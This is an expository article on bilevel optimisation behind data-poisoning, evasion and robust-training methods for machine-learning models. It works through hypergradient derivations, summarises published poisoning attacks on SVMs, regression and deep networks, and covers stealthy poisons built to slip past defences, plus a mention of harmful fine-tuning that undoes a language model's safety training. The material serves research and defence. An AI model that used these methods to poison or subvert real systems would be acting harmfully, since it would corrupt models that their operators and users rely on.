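# Bilevel optimisation in attacks on and defences of deep networks: nonconvexity and gradient-based search

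## How an attack on a trained model becomes a two-level optimisation problem

In a bilevel optimisation problem, one party makes a decision knowing that a second party will respond with the best choice available to it. The first party's problem, called the outer problem, therefore contains the second party's problem, called the inner problem. For example, a government sets road tolls knowing that drivers will choose their routes in response. Similarly, an attacker may tamper with data knowing that a company will later train a machine-learning model on it. For deep neural networks, nobody can solve such problems exactly at a realistic size, so researchers use heuristic search, which looks for a good solution without a guarantee of finding the best one. They therefore need to know when such a search finds a solution good enough to use, and what they can conclude when it fails.

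Training is itself an optimisation problem. A classifier has adjustable numbers called weights, written w. A loss function ℓ(w; z, c) measures how badly a model with weights w does on an input z whose correct label is c, and L(w; D) is the average of that loss over a data set D. Training searches for weights that make L(w; D) small. It does not check whether D can be trusted, and often D cannot be. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online service that looks for malware in PDF files and lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A malicious user can dispute correct verdicts until the system learns to misclassify files. Changing or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning.

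A poisoner cannot set the victim's weights directly. To compare two batches of poisoned data, they have to work out which weights the victim's training would produce on each, so their optimisation problem contains the victim's training problem as a second level.

### The general form

In symbols, a bilevel problem reads:

minimise F(x, y) over x, where y minimises G(x, y).

Here x is the outer party's choice and y is the inner party's. The outer party wants to minimise F, which depends on both choices. The inner party wants to minimise G by varying y while x stays fixed. Either choice may be constrained, and a party that wants to maximise a quantity minimises its negative.

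*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) traces two-level optimisation to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 economic model of two competing firms, in which a leader that anticipates the follower's reaction earns an eighth more than it would if both firms chose at the same time. *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (Bracken and McGill, 1973) studied the general mathematical problem. A companion report by Bracken and McGill, *Defense Applications of Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, applied this kind of problem to planning forces against an enemy who allocates weapons in the most damaging way.

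### Two attacks and a defence in one notation

The table applies the general form to three problems. D is the clean training set, P is a set of poisoned examples, V is a clean validation set that the attacker uses to measure damage, t is an input the attacker targets, and a is the wrong label they want the model to give it.

| Problem | Outer party and choice x | Inner party and choice y | F | G |
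|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Attacker: poisons P | Victim: weights w | −L(w; V) | L(w; D with P added) |
| Targeted poisoning | Attacker: changes Δ to some training inputs | Victim: weights w | ℓ(w; t, a) | L(w; D changed by Δ) |
| Robust training | Defender: weights w | Attacker: change δ to each input | average of ℓ(w; z + δ, c) | −F |

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treat the attacker as the leader. The attacker commits to P, the victim trains on clean and poisoned data together, and the attacker's score is the trained model's loss on the validation set V. The loss is measured on V because the attacker wants errors on inputs that the victim never trained on. Lu and colleagues note that the defender can instead move first, and that the order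 considerably affects the results.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make one particular mistake. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage, where the attacker wants one specific bag to pass as safe. The attacker again moves first, but now both parties minimise a loss, the victim on the training data and the attacker on the pair (t, a). F does not reward errors on other inputs, so the model can pass its ordinary validation tests and show no sign of the attack until it has to classify that bag. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe both general and targeted attacks as minimising the loss on a validation set that the attacker has relabelled. The attack is general if the whole set is relabelled, and targeted if only a few items are relabelled and the rest keep their correct labels.

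Robust training reverses the roles. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who leaves the training data alone and alters an input after training, which is an evasion attack. The defender moves first by fixing the weights. The attacker then looks for the change δ, within an allowed set S, that hurts those weights most:

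minimise over w the average, over examples (z, c), of the maximum over δ in S of ℓ(w; z + δ, c).

When the attacker wants to maximise the same loss that the defender wants to minimise, G = −F. In *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023) identify this as the min-max special case, which is much simpler than the general problem. Poisoning does not fit this case, because the victim minimises training loss on the poisoned data while the attacker maximises validation loss, and both can succeed at once. Poisoning can be put into min-max form by making the attacker maximise the victim's training loss instead. Lu and colleagues object that this loss need not reflect the damage on test data. The objection is sound, because a mislabelled outlier that the model never fits raises the training loss but may change no other prediction.

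The min-max form appeals to defenders because if the inner maximum is small for an example, no allowed change to that input will fool the model. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. A defender whose search stops at a weak δ will underestimate the loss and may believe the model is robust when it is not. A poisoner can search less carefully, since any poison that works demonstrates the weakness, whether or not a better one exists.

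### What the attacker knows and may change

These problems mean little until we specify what the attacker can do. Without limits, targeted poisoning is trivial because, as Geiping and colleagues observe, the attacker would insert t into the training set with the label a.

The poison budget is the share of the training data that the attacker may change or add. Geiping and colleagues usually keep it under 1%, or fewer than 500 images in a set of 50,000. The perturbation bound, epsilon, is the largest change allowed to any one input. For images it normally applies to each pixel separately, so epsilon = 8 lets each brightness value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Geiping and colleagues consider bounds up to 16, and their opening example combines a budget of 0.1% with epsilon = 8. Bounds this small keep a poisoned picture of a dog looking like a dog, so its label still seems right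 to a person who checks it. Attacks that add new points, such as those of Lu and colleagues, need no access to the victim's existing records. Lu and colleagues consider this assumption more realistic when the victim collects data from the open web.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box or perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the model. A black-box attacker sees none of the internals. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In the version Geiping and colleagues study, the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's network but not its random starting weights or the order in which training will present the data. An attacker who lacks some of this information can train a surrogate model in place of the victim's and solve the two-level problem against that. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish surrogate data, collected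 from a similar source, from a surrogate learner, which replaces an algorithm that the attacker does not know or cannot handle mathematically. The poisons then have to transfer to the victim's model. If they do not, the cause may be the search or the surrogate, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which.

Muñoz-González and colleagues defend the perfect-knowledge setting, which is often unrealistic, by arguing that it gives an upper bound on the damage. This holds if the attacker solves the outer problem exactly. If the attacker only searches heuristically, the measured damage is a lower bound on what an attacker with perfect knowledge could do.

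The same two-level formulation has been applied to large language models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses it to describe both data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, where an attacker supplies a small data set that undoes a model's safety training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats poisoning methods that do not explicitly use this formulation as heuristics for the bilevel problem, even when those methods never simulate the victim's training.

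### Gradients and the reduced objective

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable; for x² + 3y it is (2x, 3). Gradient descent takes repeated small steps against the gradient and stops where the gradient is zero, which is called a stationary point. A stationary point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point. For example, x² − y² has a saddle point at (0, 0), which is a minimum along the x-axis and a maximum along the y-axis.

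A function is convex if no chord, meaning a straight line between two points of its graph, passes below the graph. For a smooth convex function without constraints, such as x², every stationary point is a global minimum. A nonconvex function can have stationary points that are not. For example, x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 has one valley near x = 0.93, where its value is about −0.5, and a deeper one near x = −1.06, where its value is about −1.5. Gradient descent that starts at x = 2 and takes small steps settles in the shallow valley, and the gradient there gives no sign that a better solution exists. The loss of a deep network is also nonconvex in its weights.

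In a bilevel problem, the outer party optimises the reduced objective, F(x, y*(x)), where x is the outer party's choice and y*(x) is the inner party's best response to x. This function gives the outer party's result in terms of x alone, and its gradient is called the hypergradient.

For example, suppose the victim fits a single weight w to nine numbers that average 0 by minimising the mean squared distance to them, so w is their average. An attacker adds a tenth number p between −10 and 10, and training now gives w = p/10. If the validation set is the single value 0, the validation loss is w², the reduced objective is −p²/100, and the hypergradient is −p/50.

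The attacker's F in this example is −w², and p does not occur in it. An attacker who holds w fixed and asks how F changes with p gets zero, whatever p is. Lu and colleagues report the same obstacle for real poisoning problems: naive alternating gradient steps give the attacker zero gradients, because the poisons act on the validation loss only through the trained weights. The chain rule supplies what is missing:

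hypergradient = (slope of F in x) + (change of y* with x) × (slope of F in y).

For the toy victim, the first term is 0 and the second is (1/10) × (−2w), which is −p/50 again. With a real model, the difficult factor is the change of y* with x, which can be computed exactly for some convex learners but has to be approximated for deep networks. Min-max problems don't require this factor when the inner choice has no constraints. The slope of G in y is then zero at the inner solution, and since F = −G, the slope of F in y is also zero, which makes the second term zero.

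The toy problem also shows that the attacker's problem can be nonconvex even when training is convex. The attacker's objective, −p²/100, has only one stationary point, p = 0, which is the worst choice the attacker could make. The best choices are the two ends of the range, −10 and 10. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with the same outcome in which F is convex in the outer choice x and G is convex in the inner choice y. They take F(x, y) = x² − xy − y² and G = −F, keep both choices between −1 and 1, and require y = x. The reduced objective is then −x². They attribute the nonconvexity to the constraint y = x. Without it, the problem is an ordinary min-max problem that is easy to solve globally.

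### When the inner problem has several solutions

So far y*(x) has been a single response. If several values of y minimise G equally well, the reduced objective has no definite value until we specify which one the inner party picks. The inner party picks the solution that is best for the outer party in the optimistic formulation, and the one that is worst for it in the pessimistic formulation.

Salas gives a small example in which the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic readings determines whether the problem has an exact solution. The outer party minimises |x| + y over x, where y minimises −xy and lies between 0 and 1. For negative x the inner solution is y = 0, and for positive x it is y = 1. At x = 0 every allowed y is equally good. The optimistic reading sets y = 0 there, so the outer party reaches its optimum, 0, at x = 0. The pessimistic reading sets y = 1 there, so the value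 is 1. The outer party can then get as close to 0 as it likes by choosing a tiny negative x, but no x gives exactly 0. The pessimistic reading is also harder to compute. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe it as in effect a three-level task, because one must also find the worst of the inner solutions for every x.

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that the reduced objective can be discontinuous, as in this example, even when F and G are both smooth. They also show that bilevel problems built from polynomials belong, in the worst case, one level above NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Even checking a proposed solution to a bilevel problem requires solving the inner problem. Much of the difficulty disappears if G is strongly convex, meaning that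 it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, because the inner solution is then unique and, for smooth G without inner constraints, moves smoothly with x.

For min-max problems the optimistic and pessimistic readings coincide, since all the inner solutions share the same value of G and therefore the same value of F. For poisoning they can differ. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that training may have more than one solution even for a convex learner, so the attacker must score the poisons with the weights that training returns. With a deep network the attacker does not choose those weights, and a random start and a random order of the data may lead the victim to different ones on every run. An optimistic solution could depend on a lucky run, while a pessimistic one would have to work even on the least favourable run. In practice a poisoner needs something between the two, namely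 poisons that work for most of the weights the victim is likely to reach.

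## Poisoning a convex learner, where the gradient can be computed exactly

To follow the hypergradient, a poisoner has to know how the victim's trained weights change when a poison point changes slightly. For many convex learners, a formula gives this change from a single trained model. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used such a formula in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to place a single training point that raised a digit classifier's error from a few per cent to between 15% and 20%.

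A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It gives each input z a score f(z) and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Training is a convex problem that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − c·f(z)), together with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). The hinge loss is zero only if the score has the same sign as the correct label c and a size of at least 1. A constant C sets the balance between the two terms, and a smaller C means stronger regularisation. The attacker adds one point with a fixed label to the training set and chooses its position x to maximise the retrained SVM's hinge loss on a validation set.

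### Differentiating the victim's optimality conditions

Because every stationary point of a smooth convex training loss G(x, w) is a global minimum, the attacker can replace the whole inner problem with an equation:

∇w G(x, w) = 0.

Now suppose the attacker moves the poison x slightly and the victim retrains. The new weights must satisfy the same equation, so the left-hand side cannot have changed. But it depends on x in two ways, directly and through w, and the two effects must cancel:

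M + H × (dw/dx) = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of G in the weights, and it gives the change in the training gradient when the weights move. M contains the mixed second derivatives, which give the change in the training gradient when the poison moves. If H has an inverse, then dw/dx = −H⁻¹M. Let F stand for the validation loss, which the attacker wants to increase. Putting dw/dx into the chain rule gives

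hypergradient = ∇x F − Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇w F,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The implicit function theorem justifies the step in the middle. It guarantees that, wherever H has an inverse, the equation defines w as a smooth function of x nearby, even if nobody can write that function down. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, note that the hypergradient exists at every x if G is smooth and strongly convex in w.

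### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the victim fits the line y = wx to a single clean point, (1, 1), with a penalty of w²/2. The attacker adds the poison (x, −1) and may choose any x from −5 to 5. With squared losses halved, training minimises

G = ½(w − 1)² + ½(wx + 1)² + ½w².

The derivative of G in w is (2 + x²)w + x − 1. Setting it to zero gives the trained weight:

w = (1 − x)/(2 + x²).

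Here H = 2 + x², which is never below 2, so the inner problem is strongly convex whatever the attacker does. M is the derivative of the training gradient in x, which is 2xw + 1. The attacker measures damage at the validation point (1, 1), where the loss is ½(w − 1)² and its slope in w is w − 1. The loss doesn't depend on x directly, so the formula reduces to

hypergradient = −(2xw + 1)(w − 1)/(2 + x²).

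This case is small enough to check the answer by substituting w into the validation loss, which gives ½((x² + x + 1)/(x² + 2))². Its slope is zero where x² − 2x − 2 = 0, at x = 1 − √3 (about −0.73) and x = 1 + √3 (about 2.73).

| Poison position x | Trained weight w | Validation loss | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| −0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0 |
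| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2.73 | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.15 | 0.66 | −0.02 |

Without any poison, the victim would learn w = 0.5, with a validation loss of 0.125. An attacker who copies the clean point and flips its label starts at x = 1. The hypergradient there is positive, so the attacker takes small steps uphill and reaches x = 2.73, where the loss peaks at about 0.70 and the model predicts the wrong sign. An attacker who starts at x = −2 finds a negative hypergradient, moves left and stops at the edge of the box, x = −5, with a loss of about 0.30.

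The two basins exist because the poison can do harm in two ways. To the right of zero, a label of −1 pulls the line towards a negative slope. To the left, the same label pulls it towards a positive slope, which near x = −1 is the slope the victim was trying to learn. A poison at x = −0.73 improves the model. Further left, the slope that fits the poison gets closer to zero, so the poison does damage by flattening the line.

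An attacker who ends at −5 has more than doubled the clean loss and could reasonably consider the attack a success, but the best poison would do more than twice as much damage. About 43% of the allowed starting positions lead to −5. A second start from the other side would have helped, but computing the gradient more accurately would not, because it was already exact at every step.

### The attack on support vector machines

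The SVM needs a slightly different derivation because the hinge loss has a kink. Training assigns each point a coefficient between 0 and C, which determines how much the point contributes to the score. Points well on the correct side of the boundary get 0. Points that violate the margin, where c·f(z) is below 1, get C. Points with coefficients in between lie exactly on the margin, so c·f(z) = 1. These equalities, together with the condition that the coefficients of the two classes have equal sums, replace the condition that the gradient equals zero. Biggio and colleagues differentiate them with respect to the poison's position and solve the resulting linear system, which is usually small because it has one unknown for each margin point and one for the constant term in the score.

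The poison's position enters these equations only through the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and allows the boundary to curve. The attack therefore also works for nonlinear SVMs, and it produces an actual input. Earlier attacks on nonlinear learners had produced only a point in the kernel's feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn back into data.

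The formula holds only while no training point changes group, for instance from the margin to the points with coefficient 0. Biggio and colleagues therefore take small steps of fixed length and update the SVM solution after each one, stopping when a step barely raises the validation loss. If the poisoning point moves into the group with coefficient 0, its gradient vanishes and the search stalls. To avoid this, they start from a copy of a point in the class under attack, with its label flipped.

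They first tested the method in two dimensions, where they could check it by brute force. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. They retrained the SVM with the poison at positions throughout a square from −5 to 5 and mapped the resulting error. With a linear kernel, the loss keeps growing as the poison moves away from the data, so they confined the search to a smaller square, where it ended in a corner. With a curved boundary, the search found a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the square.

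The main test used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, with 100 training images and 500 validation images for each pair. A single poison, about 1% of the training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures were measured with the mislabelled copy already in the training set at its starting position, so the increase comes from moving the poison rather than from the wrong label alone. The attack visibly changed the images, straightening the lower part of a 7 until it resembled a 1.

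These runs were chosen as examples. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisons and averaged over random samples of the data, the error grew steadily with the share of poison. It also varied a great deal between runs, which they attribute to the small data sets. They placed the poisons one after another instead of optimising them together, so a better joint attack may exist. The attacker also has to control the poison's label, which is often impossible. For example, a spammer can send any message to a spam filter's users but cannot decide how they will label it.

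### Cost and the conjugate-gradient shortcut

In the general formula, H requires the most time and memory. For a model with p weights, it has p² entries, and Muñoz-González and colleagues state that computing and inverting it takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 pixel weights, so H has about 615,000 entries, which is easily manageable. For a model with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries and need about four terabytes of memory at four bytes per entry.

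The attacker can avoid most of this cost because the formula uses H⁻¹ only in the product v = H⁻¹∇w F. It is enough to solve the linear system Hv = ∇w F for that one vector. The conjugate-gradient method does this by successive approximation, and each round requires only the product of H with some vector z. That product is the rate at which the training gradient changes when the weights move along z, so for a small number h,

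Hz ≈ [∇w G(x, w + hz) − ∇w G(x, w)]/h.

Two gradient evaluations thus replace a matrix with p² entries, and a similar difference gives Mᵀv without building M.

The shortcut still requires accurate training. The derivation assumed that the training gradient is exactly zero, but real training stops when the gradient is small. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that if the stopping rule is too loose, the hypergradient may be too imprecise to use. They consider the method impractical for deep networks, partly for this reason.

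Grazzi and colleagues analyse an attacker who solves both the training problem and the linear system only approximately, using random samples of the data. For strongly convex training losses, they prove that such a search can reach a point where the hypergradient is nearly zero, even if the reduced objective is nonconvex. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. The result guarantees only an approximately stationary point. In the one-weight example, both the best poison, at 2.73, and the edge of the box, at −5, would satisfy it. The edge counts as stationary because the objective there rises only in the direction that leaves the box.

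### Whether linear classifiers need the exact method

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether an attacker needs bilevel optimisation when the victim is a linear classifier. Their alternative leaves the victim's training out of the calculation. The attacker picks a class, finds a point where its examples are densest, and puts a poisoning example there, labelled as another class. The attacker estimates the density by adding up bell-shaped curves centred on validation examples of the chosen class. Each poisoning example is a weighted mixture of existing examples, and the search adjusts only the weights. Mixing 15 examples was enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, whereas a search over pixel values would have 784 or 3,072 variables. The method still uses gradient ascent, but on the density instead of the validation loss.

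Cinà and colleagues compared this heuristic with the 2012 attack on linear SVMs and with a later version of that attack for logistic regression. Logistic regression is also a linear classifier with a convex training loss. They used 400 training images for each pair of MNIST digits and 300 for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and ran every test five times. The table gives the average time in seconds taken to generate enough poisons to make up 20% of the training set.

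| Victim and classes | Bilevel attack, C = 1 | Heuristic, C = 1 | Bilevel attack, C = 100 | Heuristic, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 | 149 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 | 460 | 11 |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 116 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 | 9 | 6,386 | 9 |

In the most extreme case, the bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours and the heuristic took nine seconds. The heuristic reduced test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and reduced it more on MNIST when regularisation was weak. The heuristic used only the validation set, whereas the bilevel attacks also used the victim's training data.

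This result is surprising because the heuristic puts its poisons in the wrong place by the standard of the bilevel problem. In a two-dimensional illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the validation loss is highest when the poison lies far out in one corner, but the heuristic puts it in the middle of a class. The older attacks compute the gradient exactly and then climb to a local maximum, one poison at a time, so Cinà and colleagues are too generous in describing them as solving the bilevel problem exactly. These attacks also maximise a loss on validation data, while the comparison measures accuracy on test data. Any of these differences could let a cruder method do as well. Where the heuristic did more damage, the bilevel attack had not found the most harmful set of poisons, despite its exact gradients.

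### Regression attacks in 2026

Recent work on regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, includes a case in which computing the gradient is clearly worthwhile. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) studies inner problems that are convex but not strongly convex. For example, suppose a model has two identical input features and no penalty on its weights. Training then determines only the sum of the two weights, and every way of dividing that sum between them fits the data equally well. H therefore has no inverse, so the formula for dw/dx cannot be used.

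Solla and Royset add a small multiple of the squared weights to the inner problem, so that it has only one solution, and smooth any kinks in the training loss. They compute hypergradients for this modified problem and gradually shrink both changes. They prove that, under certain local conditions, the points the search converges to are stationary for the original problem. Because the reduced objective can also have kinks, each step combines hypergradients from several nearby points.

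In the poisoning test, the attacker changes the target values of existing training points. The victim fits a linear model with 50 features to 100 points, with a penalty on the absolute and squared size of the weights. On average over five generated data sets, the attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to about 17. A random search over 2,000 allowed changes raised it only to 11.3. The theory requires at least 101 hypergradients per step, but using five did the same damage and cut the attack's running time from 34 seconds to 3, compared with 26 seconds for the random search.

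Solla and Royset describe the largest allowed change as 3% of the magnitude of the target values, but their budget limits the squared length of the change, so the change itself can be about 17% as large as the targets. The penalty on squared weights also makes this inner problem strongly convex, so the test shows that the method can handle kinks but not whether it can handle multiple inner solutions.

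An attack that does great damage may still fail if the victim notices the poisons and discards them. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, therefore give the attacker a combined objective:

α × (validation loss) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The risk term is lowest for a poison roughly one typical prediction error above or below the line fitted to clean data, where it looks like an ordinary noisy point. Both terms have to be rescaled first, because otherwise the risk term dominates and a small reduction in α moves the poisons from far outside the data to the middle of it.

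Because the bilevel problem is nonconvex, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues look only for local optima. They differentiate backwards through a limited number of training steps instead of using the exact formula. They attacked linear regression on four data sets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. They tested poison shares from 0 to 45%, using ten random splits of the data.

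Without a defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage. But against the stealthiest attack, most defences did more harm than good. Against the most aggressive attack, some defences helped only when poisons made up less than about 15% of the data, and above that they made the model worse than no defence. The defence TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. In a synthetic example, it began to miss poisons once they exceeded about 24% of the data, even though it was given the number of poisons. By then the poisons had pulled the fitted line so far towards themselves that clean points could have larger errors than the poisons.

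Part of the harm may come from how the defences were set up. Most of them require the share of points to reject to be set in advance, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it at 40% in the tests on real data. When few points are poisoned, rejecting 40% necessarily discards many clean ones.

Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need this number. It estimates how uncertain the regression's predictions are and rejects points that lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. It did better than most other defences when poisons made up more than 20–30% of the data. However, the attacker had optimised the poisons against an undefended model, so BayesClean may still fail against poisons designed to evade it.

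## What changes when the learner is a deep network

The formula for a convex learner's response assumed that every stationary point of the training loss was a global minimum and that the Hessian H was invertible. A deep network passes its input through several layers of weights in turn, and both assumptions fail even with two layers of one weight each.

### The smallest two-layer network

Take a network that multiplies its input z by w₁ and then by w₂, and train it on one example, the input 1 with the target 1. The squared loss is

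L = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but it is 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The chord between the two minima therefore passes below the graph, so the loss is nonconvex. Replacing the product w₁w₂ with a single weight w would give the convex loss (w − 1)², and the network could still compute the same functions. The nonconvexity therefore comes from splitting one weight into two. The origin is a saddle point because, moving away from it, the loss falls along the line w₁ = w₂ and rises along w₁ = −w₂.

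The minima also form a curve. Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly, including (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). At (1, 1), all four entries of H equal 2, so H maps (1, −1), the direction along the curve, to zero and therefore has no inverse. If an attacker moves the target from 1 to a nearby value x, both rows of the equation M + H × (dw/dx) = 0 reduce to a + b = 1, where a and b are the rates at which w₁ and w₂ change with x. Both a = 1, b = 0 and a = 100, b = −99 satisfy this condition.

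This ambiguity doesn't matter if the attacker cares only about the network's predictions, because the product w₁w₂ changes at the rate a + b, which is always 1. Other flat directions do matter. In the earlier example of a model with two identical features, the prediction for a validation input of (1, 0) is the first weight alone, which training leaves undetermined. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes weight changes that preserve the output on every input from those that preserve it only on some of the data. An attacker who measures damage on validation data can ignore the first kind but not the second.

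The minimum the victim reaches depends on where training starts. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. Training therefore ends near (2.06, 0.49) if it starts from (2, 0), and near (0.49, 2.06) if it starts from (0, 2).

A penalty on large weights removes the flat direction but not the nonconvexity. With (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss and λ small, only two minima remain, close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and H is invertible at both. However, the curvature in the flattest direction is only 2λ, which for λ = 0.01 is 0.02, compared with 3.98 in the steepest direction. In a model with many weights, such a wide range of curvatures makes the linear system for the hypergradient slow to solve and sensitive to errors.

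### Symmetries in larger networks

Larger networks have many more equivalent solutions. A hidden unit is one of the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. If the units use tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of one unit. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings.

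ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), have a continuous symmetry instead of the sign flip. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number preserves the output. Zhao and colleagues also describe a continuous symmetry in attention, the component of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the others. Attention multiplies two weight matrices, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse also preserves the output. For an attention component of width 64, this gives 64², or 4,096, independent flat directions.

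*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) analyses a matrix built from the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Rescaling makes this matrix singular (not invertible) at every setting of the weights, while swaps make it singular only at special settings, such as those where two units coincide. Swaps also create saddle points. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths between equivalent minima that pass through a point where two units have identical weights. At these points the gradient is zero and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, so the loss has no curvature in some directions. These points outnumber the equivalent minima, and the paper's tests on a toy network and a digit classifier confirmed that some of them are saddles.

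*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the effect with a loss that depends only on the sum and the product of two weights. The loss is lowest when the sum is 3 and the product is 2, so it has minima at (1, 2) and (2, 1). There is a saddle between them, where both weights equal the cube root of 3.

Removing the known symmetries would only partly simplify the problem. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proposes treating all settings related by swaps and rescalings as a single point. But *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the Hessian has symmetries that swaps and rescalings don't account for. The same paper also points out that the loss of a ReLU network has kinks where units switch on or off, and that the usual software for computing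 derivatives leaves out the curvature concentrated there.

### Nonconvex in the weights or in the input

An evasion attacker leaves the weights fixed and searches over inputs, so what matters is how the loss varies with the input z, not with the weights. For a linear classifier, the attacker can write down the best change directly by moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. The attacker has no such formula for a network with hidden units, and gradient-based search can stop at a local maximum. For example, two ReLU units can compute max(0, z) + max(0, −z), which is |z|. If an attacker wants the highest score between z = −1 and z = 2 and starts at z = −0.2, gradient ascent moves left and stops at z = −1 with a score of 1, although z = 2 gives a score of 2.

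A model's loss can be nonconvex in the weights but convex in the input, or the reverse. The smallest two-layer network has the loss (w₁w₂z − 1)², which is nonconvex in the weights w₁ and w₂ but convex in the input z when the weights are fixed. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel has a convex training problem, but its score can rise and fall many times across the input space, which is why Biggio and colleagues could expect only a local maximum when they moved their poisoning point. Robust training of a deep network has both kinds of nonconvexity, because the defender searches over weights and the attacker searches over inputs.

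### When the response jumps

Once the inner party's loss has several valleys, a tiny change in the outer choice can move its lowest point from one valley to another. Suppose the inner party minimises

G(x, y) = (y² − 1)² + xy.

At x = 0 the valleys at y = −1 and y = 1 are equally deep. A slightly negative x makes the valley near y = 1 deeper, and a slightly positive x makes the one near y = −1 deeper. The best response therefore jumps from about 1 to about −1 as x increases through zero.

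Suppose the outer party minimises x + y, with x between −1 and 1. Near zero, on either side of the jump, the second derivative of G in y is about 8, so dy/dx is about −1/8 and the hypergradient is about 7/8. An outer party that starts at x = −0.01 and follows this gradient moves left to x = −1, where x + y is about 0.11. Moving right to x = 0.01 would have reduced the objective from 0.99 to −0.99. The hypergradient is correct wherever it exists, but it does not reflect the drop in the objective at the jump.

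Gradient descent doesn't compare the depths of the valleys, so a victim that trains with it may not switch valleys at x = 0. If the victim always starts training at y = 0.1, it ends in the right-hand valley until x reaches about 0.40. If it starts from its previous solution in that valley, it stays there until the valley disappears at about x = 1.54. The attacker's reduced objective therefore depends on how the victim trains, even though G is the same. An attack computed for the global minimum could fail against a victim whose training ends at a different minimum.

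### When a stationary point passes for a solution

Many algorithms for nonconvex inner problems replace the condition that y minimises G with the weaker condition that the gradient of G in y is zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, show how this can go wrong. They take

F = (x − 2)² + y² and G = y⁴/4 − xy²/2.

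The slope of G in y is y(y² − x), which is zero at y = 0 for every x. For positive x, y = 0 is a local maximum of G, and the minima are at y = ±√x. A method that accepts any point where the slope is zero can choose x = 2 and y = 0 and report F = 0, the lowest value F can take. At x = 2 the inner party would respond with y = ±√2, which gives F = 2. For positive x the true reduced objective is (x − 2)² + x, and its minimum is 1.75, at x = 1.5.

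The resulting choice is only slightly worse than the best one, 2 against 1.75, but the reported value is badly wrong. A defender who relied on it would think the problem had gone away. The hypergradient formula doesn't reveal the error either, because the second derivative of G at the false solution is −2, which is invertible, and the formula gives exactly zero.

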